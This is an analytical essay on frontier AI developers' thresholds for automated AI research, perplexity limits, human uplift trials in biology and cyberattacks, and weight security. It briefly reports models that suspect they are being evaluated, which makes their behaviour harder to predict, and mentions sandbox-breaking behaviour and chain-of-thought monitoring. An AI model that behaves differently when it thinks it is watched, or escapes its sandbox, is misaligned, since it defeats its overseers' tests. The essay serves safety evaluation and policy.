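Faster research could also speed up oversight. OpenAI expects automated research to strengthen work on alignment (making models act as people intend) and the defence of critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). If safety work also became five times faster, the six months in the example would shrink to about five weeks, and the team would be no further behind than before. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring,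 but in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he doubts that this help will come fast enough to allow training to accelerate as much as may be possible. The threat model therefore depends on how fast AI progress is relative to safety work, but the thresholds measure only the speed of AI progress.

### What each developer would have to measure

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would need different evidence to decide that a model had crossed their thresholds for automated AI research, and some of that evidence would be available much earlier than the rest.

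| Threshold | What the developer has to measure | When the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | How much more its researchers achieve than in 2024 | Once researchers use the model |
| OpenAI, Critical, by leading indicator | Whether an agent does research better than people | Possibly before progress speeds up |
| OpenAI, Critical, by lagging indicator | The time between generations, compared with 2024 | After several months at the faster pace |
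| Google, acceleration | The speed of AI progress, compared with "historical rates" | After progress has sped up |
| Google, automation | Whether a model can do any research team's work, and the cost | Possibly before progress speeds up |
| Anthropic, "dramatic acceleration" | The speed of progress, and how much of it is due to AI | After progress has sped up |

OpenAI can't directly observe whether a model has reached its High threshold, and has to estimate what its researchers would have achieved without the model. Giving every researcher an assistant wouldn't necessarily double the pace of research, because researchers compete for computing power and wait for experiments to finish.

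A simple formula shows how far apart the thresholds are. If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, progress would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace, and four-fifths of it to reach the fivefold increase in OpenAI's lagging indicator. Google's automation threshold covers *any* team working on AI capabilities, so a model would have to be able to automate even the hardest team to reach it. A model that could replace nine out of ten teams with equal workloads would not reach the threshold, although by the formula it could speed up progress tenfold.

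Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes Anthropic's threshold as concerning "dramatic acceleration". If this means a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, Anthropic has to measure the overall pace of progress and then separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as those in computing power or staff numbers. The other two companies' thresholds also involve causes. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires the model to be "causing" the faster improvement, and Google's acceleration threshold requires that someone has used the model to speed up development.

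### When a lagging indicator comes too late

OpenAI's lagging indicator is met only after the faster pace has lasted for several months. In three months at five times the 2024 pace, the company would make fifteen months' worth of progress and produce about three new generations of models. OpenAI would then have to halt development, but the models that needed new safeguards might already exist.

Using annual averages adds to the delay. Suppose a company's pace rises steadily over a year, from its normal level to three times that level. Its average for the year is twice the normal pace, so a developer looking for a doubling in the annual average would find one only in December, even though the actual pace had been more than double the normal pace since the summer.

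Lagging indicators do have the advantage of being harder to dispute. OpenAI's leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", does not specify which tasks the agent must do or which scientists it must outperform. Tests of research ability also tend to supply the problem, although much of a scientist's skill lies in choosing one. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

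OpenAI reduces the risk of a late warning in two ways. Either indicator is enough for a Critical rating, so the company doesn't have to wait for the slower one. It also treats the High threshold as an earlier sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". OpenAI says that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will require.

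As a general safeguard against late warnings, Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model could reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. These may draw on test results and expert assessments. But the research levels are in an odd order. A new model that could replace any research team would meet the automation threshold on its first day, but it could not meet the acceleration threshold until people had used it enough to speed up progress. The acceleration threshold has the weaker recommended security of the two.

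### Google's own progress as evidence

When Google tests for misuse, it assumes that others might work much harder than its testers to draw out a dangerous capability, so it makes its tests conservative. But as a leading AI company, it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. For this capability, it therefore allows itself to consider how much its models have sped up its own research, in addition to test results.

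It is sensible for Google to use evidence from its own engineers' work with its models, which no outside attacker could supply. The company has strong commercial reasons to get as much research as possible out of its models, and its engineers use them on real problems for months. If they can't speed up AI development much with a model, a thief with fewer researchers and less computing power probably can't either.

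Another frontier developer could organise its research around AI more thoroughly than Google and get more from a model of similar ability. Google's record of its own progress could therefore greatly understate what its model makes possible. The record also takes time to build up, so it provides little evidence about a model that has just finished training. Google does not specify which information about its progress it would use, or how large an increase counts as "substantially accelerating".

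Google also expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and gives this as a reason for not recommending even stronger protection of the weights. But if the speed of research depends on several models, the software around them and how people work, it is partly a property of the company. A developer that applies the threshold to one model at a time may then miss the acceleration.

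### Anthropic's November decision

This difficulty is central to a dispute about Anthropic. In November 2026, the system card for Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model did not trigger the category for AI that accelerates research, which thezvi calls "Autonomy Threat Model 2" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A few days earlier, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

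METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. To measure progress, it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

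According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration in model improvement to AI, but warned that this figure was uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. The acceleration came mainly from researchers using models as assistants, so a threshold that required full automation would have missed it.

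It is unclear from these numbers whether AI has doubled the pace of research. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then without AI, progress would have run at about 1.18 times its earlier pace. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives 1.6, so AI made research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. At the top of METR's plausible range, a threefold increase, the same calculation gives about 2.1. The central estimate is therefore below a doubling, but a doubling is well within the uncertainty.

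Cotra, however, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. thezvi likewise argued that, given METR's report, Anthropic could not confidently deny that threat model 2 applied. He noted, though, that METR's estimate was for an internal system called Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. He added that METR had tested a version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. He considers Models 3 and 4 reasonably close in ability.

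Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.2 could therefore be correct even if the company as a whole had crossed the threshold with the help of an unreleased model. The finding would then offer little reassurance, because the danger in this threat model arises inside the company, where the strongest unreleased models are used. A system card published with each public release is poorly suited to detecting that danger.

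Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

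#### How good is the estimate?

The result depends heavily on which models are counted. Anthropic's system cards had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi concedes that, counting only public models, one could argue that progress jumped once with the Mythos models and otherwise continued at the same pace. Outsiders who rely on released models may therefore see an acceleration months late, or mistake it for a one-off improvement.

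METR also gave reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent this over the following year, but it was not confident of this and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

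Staff surveys showed much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is different from the company's. The formula for partial automation shows how both figures could be true. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 52% of the work that determines progress and did not speed up the other 48%, the company would progress only 1.9 times as fast.

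### Developers' measurements of themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their own measures of how much research AI does. Anthropic announced in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so a flaw in how Claude judges research could affect both the work and the score.

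The index also measures the share of work that Claude leads, rather than the speed of research. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and had no effect on anything else, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, which the 26% leaves out, and it may take a long time over the work it leads. Such an index is closer to a leading indicator, since the share of work that AI leads could rise well before the pace of progress does.

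In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still required human intervention. The intern was a goal OpenAI had set for itself, separate from the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It sounds fairly close to the engineering assistant in the High threshold, but that threshold depends on the effect on every researcher, which a list of completed tasks doesn't measure. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

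Developers have reasons to report a figure that is too high or too low. A high figure may impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR examined it. But a figure above a threshold can bring burdensome obligations and calls for a pause. Developers usually also choose the baseline, the benchmarks and the publication date.

METR's investigation is the best check so far, but it is only partial. Anthropic invited METR and had the right to redact non-public information. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a dilemma for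 a threshold about research speed, because the details that would prove an acceleration could also help others speed up. Independent evaluators who see everything and publish only their findings can reduce the problem, but outsiders still can't repeat their work.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In September, OpenAI called for shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and for oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a specific measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. Later training and prompting draw out abilities the model has already acquired, such as following instructions.

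A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *q* over text outside its training data, where *q* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Lower is better for both, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero. The table converts OpenAI's approximate figures into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

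| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", as yet unknown |

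Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They might meet that condition by developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down as it works. After seeing how suddenly OpenAI's models began to solve mathematical problems, he thinks pretraining research could produce an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027.

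Such a limit would name neither an actor nor a harm. The other thresholds without an attacker at least describe a dangerous act, a quantity of harm or a change in the pace of research. Pachocki leaves out the harm too because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, and he does not know what will appear at 0.7. A developer can't write a threat model for a danger it has not thought of, but it can still decide to be better prepared before it continues.

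Perplexity could also give an earlier warning than most tests, since a developer can measure it during pretraining, before anyone has drawn out the model's abilities. But it is a lagging sign of automated research, because the score improves only after the research has succeeded, and a developer can't tell from it whether people or machines did the work. OpenAI's scores improved sharply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and partly to automation. He says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

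#### What perplexity leaves out

OpenAI acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different training data and test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because every text is partly unpredictable.

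The unknown lowest possible score matters for anyone setting a limit. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of a model's avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but only 17% if it were 0.3. As scores approach the minimum, smaller changes would correspond to larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would become steadily more permissive.

The most serious weakness is probably that perplexity leaves out reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. That period includes the step from o1 to o3, which OpenAI uses to define a generational improvement in its Critical threshold. A limit on perplexity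 alone could therefore have missed the kind of progress that OpenAI's existing threshold was written to catch.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently, and the score is an average per token. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, a score of 0.8 for the first is equivalent to 1.0 for the second. Averaging per character would remove this difference, but scores would still depend on the test text. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which is a narrow sample of language, and outsiders can't verify them, as InfoCom notes in a later article. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

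A lower score doesn't always mean a more accurate model, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that when a model becomes more confident, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy rises by a matching amount. For example, a model that is 80% sure of each of its answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and right 80% of the time, has a log-perplexity of 0.50. A model that is 99.5% sure of each answer but right 90% of the time has a worse log-perplexity, 0.53, because each confident mistake adds so much to the score. This matters less for the large differences in OpenAI's table than it would for two models on either side of a precise limit.

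OpenAI appears to accept that perplexity isn't enough on its own. At the end of November, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and recommended using it alongside other evaluations. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. For the first limit, they would judge developers on their ability to keep monitoring their models, since this has become harder as models have improved.

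Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Reuters observed that the proposal also does not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). To make the scores comparable, an independent body could test every developer's base model on the same private collection of new text and average the result per character. Developers would have to let that body test their most valuable unreleased models, which is more access than a published score requires.

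## What does a test with a named actor show that a test of the model alone does not?

A developer can measure perplexity with only a model and some text, but needs evidence about novices to decide whether a model meets a threshold about them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to test for misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model. Researchers give the model to one group, leave another with the tools it would otherwise have, and compare the results.

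### What naming an actor settles

Once a threshold names an actor, the tester has to decide who can take part, what the comparison group can use, and what counts as success. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues made all three decisions before testing whether a model helped non-experts plan attacks (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Most of the researchers worked at Amazon.

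For biology, participants had to have taken at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have completed a degree in the field. The comparison group used an ordinary search engine. Each participant received a fictional attacker's life history and motives, and planned an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists who did not know which participants had used the model graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

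A tester could test the model alone by asking it to write the plan and giving that plan to the same specialists. This would be quicker and would show how good the model's plan was, but not how much better it was than a novice's plan based on web searches. If the important steps were easy to find online, the model could score well without providing any uplift. The main advantage of naming an actor is that the tester has to establish how well that actor does without the model.

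The internet-only baseline is getting harder to enforce because search engines now include AI answers. Researchers have to block these answers, which leaves the comparison group with worse search tools than most people use. This restriction suits a threshold like OpenAI's, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but it is less realistic for a threshold that compares a model with what the public can use today.

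Naming an actor also gives the tester a population to recruit from, though testers define "novice" differently. Gupta and colleagues would exclude a philosophy student who had never taken a biology course, but that student would qualify for two other studies of novices, described below. A trial can match an attacker's skill fairly well but not their determination, and no entry requirement can change the fact that volunteers are paid, have nothing to hide, and can stop whenever they like.

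Tests of the model alone can use human skill to grade how difficult a task is. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, and finds that models progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025. These grades don't measure how much an apprentice would gain from using the model.

Developers and researchers sometimes blur the distinction between these two kinds of test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates the risk that a model helps attackers from the risk that it attacks by itself, but it measures that help mainly with capture-the-flag challenges, which normally test a model on its own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term, partly because the word does not specify a study's design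 or the quantity it estimates.

### Do models help novices in a laboratory?

Most early trials tested written plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether novices could do the physical work.

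The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

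From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without instructions or teaching beyond safety training and an introduction to using AI, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus (one widely used in gene therapy) and measuring RNA. The second, third and fourth tasks formed the core sequence. Success depended on laboratory measurements, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

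| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The models made no significant difference to the preregistered main outcome, which was completing the core sequence. But only nine people completed it, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

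The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' ability. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could do such a task with the internet alone, about 14% could do it with AI, though the true figure might be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The gains did not multiply from task to task, and the estimate for the core sequence as a whole was 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

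There were other signs of a modest benefit. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial ended after eight weeks, too early to tell whether people who got further would have finished in sixteen.

The trial is reasonable evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about whether a novice could make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real attempt, but participants could not ask other people for help or study at home. The trial also does not establish whether this result would meet OpenAI's High threshold for biology, because OpenAI does not say whether making success 1.4 times as likely counts as "meaningful" assistance.

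According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, such trials understate the risk because people exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice rather than reading. The trial gives this argument mixed support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved harder than they had expected. They also caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

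### When a model does better without its user

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. The leading model scored 43.8% when the test first appeared, while virologists answering questions in their specialities scored 22.1%. A developer who looked only at those scores might have expected novices with AI to do much better in the laboratory than they did.

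Laboratory work and written questions require different skills, so a fairer comparison gives people and models the same questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with eight sets of digital tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, so 3.4 is the one to compare with Hong and colleagues' 1.42. Even by this measure, AI helped much more on a computer than at a laboratory bench.

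The models often did better still without the novices.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best | Not given |

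On the first two tests, people who could have copied a good model's answer scored well below the model, which may be partly because they distrusted it. Of the participants with AI, 83% tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Deferring to the model could be a mistake in the laboratory, because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Joe Torres, who co-led the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In both studies, the novices' difficulty may have been that they could not tell when the model was right.

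Participants may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to handle the equipment. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

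Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap in attack planning. For all four kinds of weapon, specialists sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equivalent to an expert's. But radiological weapons were the only kind for which the researchers could confirm that model-assisted plans were materially better than plans people wrote using public tools.

A high score for a model alone can therefore overstate what a novice would gain from it. That may be the right error for a safety test to make, because a determined attacker might practise for months or ask a more skilled friend for help. The models have also kept improving. Hindustan Times reports that the latest ones score between 55% and 61% on the virology test without human help, while the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 28% with the models of 2025. A trial with untrained volunteers estimates what a typical beginner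 would achieve today. To estimate the worst case, a tester could train the participants, but more training would make them less like the novices the threshold describes.

### When a person succeeds where the model cannot

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with AI instead scored higher than even the best model alone. People may have added something by questioning several models and combining their answers, but there are other explanations. The models had to answer at once, while the participants had plenty of time, web search and an AI research tool. A few participants also found the exam's questions online, so the researchers stopped using the exam early. Only ten people did the written tests, so one or two unusually good participants could have raised the average.

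Growing cells is a clearer example. A chatbot can't do this alone because it can't handle lab equipment, so it would score zero on a test that counted only completed work. Yet if the estimate is right, the share of people who succeeded was 13.5 percentage points higher with its help than without it. To test the model alone, the tester would have to either ask it questions about growing cells, which wouldn't show whether a novice could use the answers, or connect it to a robot, which most novices don't have.

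The same can happen in work with no physical steps. For example, METR saw Anthropic's models help researchers, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced unfinished exploits that a skilled developer might complete. A threshold that requires the model to act alone would miss this kind of help, and a trial with novices would probably miss it too, because they could not finish the work either.

### Does the user's skill still matter?

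In cybersecurity, the closest equivalent to the laboratory trial is a study that AISI commissioned from RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 people of differing skill and gave half of them AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attacks, each made up of several challenges. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

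The models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. The researchers call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than making every later step easier. Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore shows what novices gained from the models as released, and they might gain more with the safeguards removed.

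RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

Two things changed between the studies, so this may not simply be another case of a model doing better alone than with a user. The agents used newer models, and they could act directly, whereas the chatbots of 2025 mostly gave advice. RAND's results don't show which change mattered more. The human trial also became outdated quickly. Participants finished in January 2026, and by the time RAND published the results in May, anyone able to install Claude Code could solve challenges that nearly all the participants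 had failed to solve.

For tasks like these, naming a novice as the actor adds little to the test. If RAND repeated the trial and gave people Claude Code, the result would depend mostly on whether they could install it and describe what they wanted. The person and the model would then succeed or fail together, so a test of the model alone would give nearly the same result for much less money.

This may not hold for harder tasks. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity company, in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from the agents, while less skilled teams that used them did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a skilled user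 can redirect a model that gets stuck or takes a bad approach.

Automation could also make laboratory skill less important in biology. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by a model. An attacker's access to equipment might then matter more than their training, and a trial that selects participants by education would not measure differences in access.

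### Which actors do developers consider?

Naming an actor can also connect a test to real attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends an approach in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers should state their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and resources, and consider attackers from novices to advanced persistent threats, the well-resourced groups that can stay hidden in a network for months. The Forum recommends that developers then find the steps in an attack that currently stop each attacker and test whether a model helps with them.

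The thresholds cover much less of this range. According to the Forum, cyber thresholds typically concern models that greatly help people with limited expertise and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. It acknowledges that frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these may be able to do the most harm.

Even the agreement about novices is weaker than this summary suggests. The Forum reproduces six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026, and only Amazon and Microsoft name an actor. Amazon's actor is "moderately skilled", with an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks. Microsoft's actors range from low-skilled people to experts, and its highest level includes help to a "well-resourced and expert actor", so Microsoft is an exception to the omission of experts.

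Thresholds that name skill levels can miss people who fall between those levels. A biology graduate has too much training to count as a non-expert in Gupta and colleagues' study, but probably too little to count as the expert in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the people a model helps most might be in neither group.

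Testing several skill levels would reduce this problem, but it requires many more participants. If RAND's 157 people had been split equally into two skill levels, and half of each had used AI, each group would have had about 39. A difference of 18 percentage points could then easily have a margin of error of 20 points, which is too large to tell whether AI had helped.

Experts are also hard to study because they often succeed without AI. In an invented example, a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% and a state laboratory's from 60% to 66%. The novice's chance doubles while the laboratory's rises by only a tenth, but the laboratory gains six percentage points to the novice's one. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that a modest improvement could matter more for states because they also have specialists, private data and advanced equipment. They recommend reporting uplift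 separately for each kind of user. For experts, the time or money saved may be more informative than the share who succeed.

The Forum leaves open whether uplift should mean helping one attacker carry out an enormous attack or helping so many novices that defenders can't cope. A trial can estimate how much more likely each participant is to succeed, but not how many people outside the trial would try. To judge whether defenders could cope, a developer still has to estimate the number of attackers, as it would to calculate total expected harm.

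## Which safeguards follow when a threshold does not say who is dangerous?

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards, and most safeguards work against a particular kind of person. For example, filtering requests stops malicious users, while guarding a data centre stops thieves. A threshold about novices at least suggests whom to stop. If a threshold names no attacker, the developer has to decide later whom to stop, or choose safeguards that work no matter who is responsible.

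### Who might steal the weights?

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use all its capabilities, so Google recommends a security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels. The security levels come from RAND, which grades them by the attackers they should withstand. Each of RAND's five levels corresponds to one of the attacker classes, OC1 to OC5, that Murray and colleagues used in their risk models.

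| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Google's thresholds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: amateurs | None |
| 2 | OC2: professionals who attack opportunistically | None |
| 2+ (Google's addition) | OC2, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation |
| 3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Research acceleration |
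| 4 | OC4: ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Research automation |
| 5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the measures RAND lists for each. Its level 2+ may add background checks for staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response, and exercises in which specialists imitate well-resourced attackers. These additions would guard against much the same attackers as those in RAND's OC3 class, but Google doesn't say how much of that class level 2+ should withstand.

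The CBRN threshold specifies low to medium resourced actors, and Google uses this to limit the protection it recommends. Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, because some CBRN attacks are hard to defend against. But it thinks the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the OC3 level.

This reasoning works only if the thief is also the user. A criminal syndicate could steal the model and sell it, or an intelligence agency could steal it and lose control of its copy. Once the weights were online, someone who wanted to make a weapon would need no hacking skill to get them. A threshold that names the user therefore doesn't settle how capable a thief the developer should prepare for.

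The cyber threshold names no threat actor, so Google has to consider separately who might want the model. It says that well-resourced states might, which would seem to call for level 4 or 5. Yet it recommends level 2+ here too, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and stronger security would hold back innovation. In effect, Google accepts that a determined state might get the weights. The argument is weaker if nobody notices the theft, because defenders would not know they had to adapt, and a state that stole such a model for espionage would have good reason to hide the theft.

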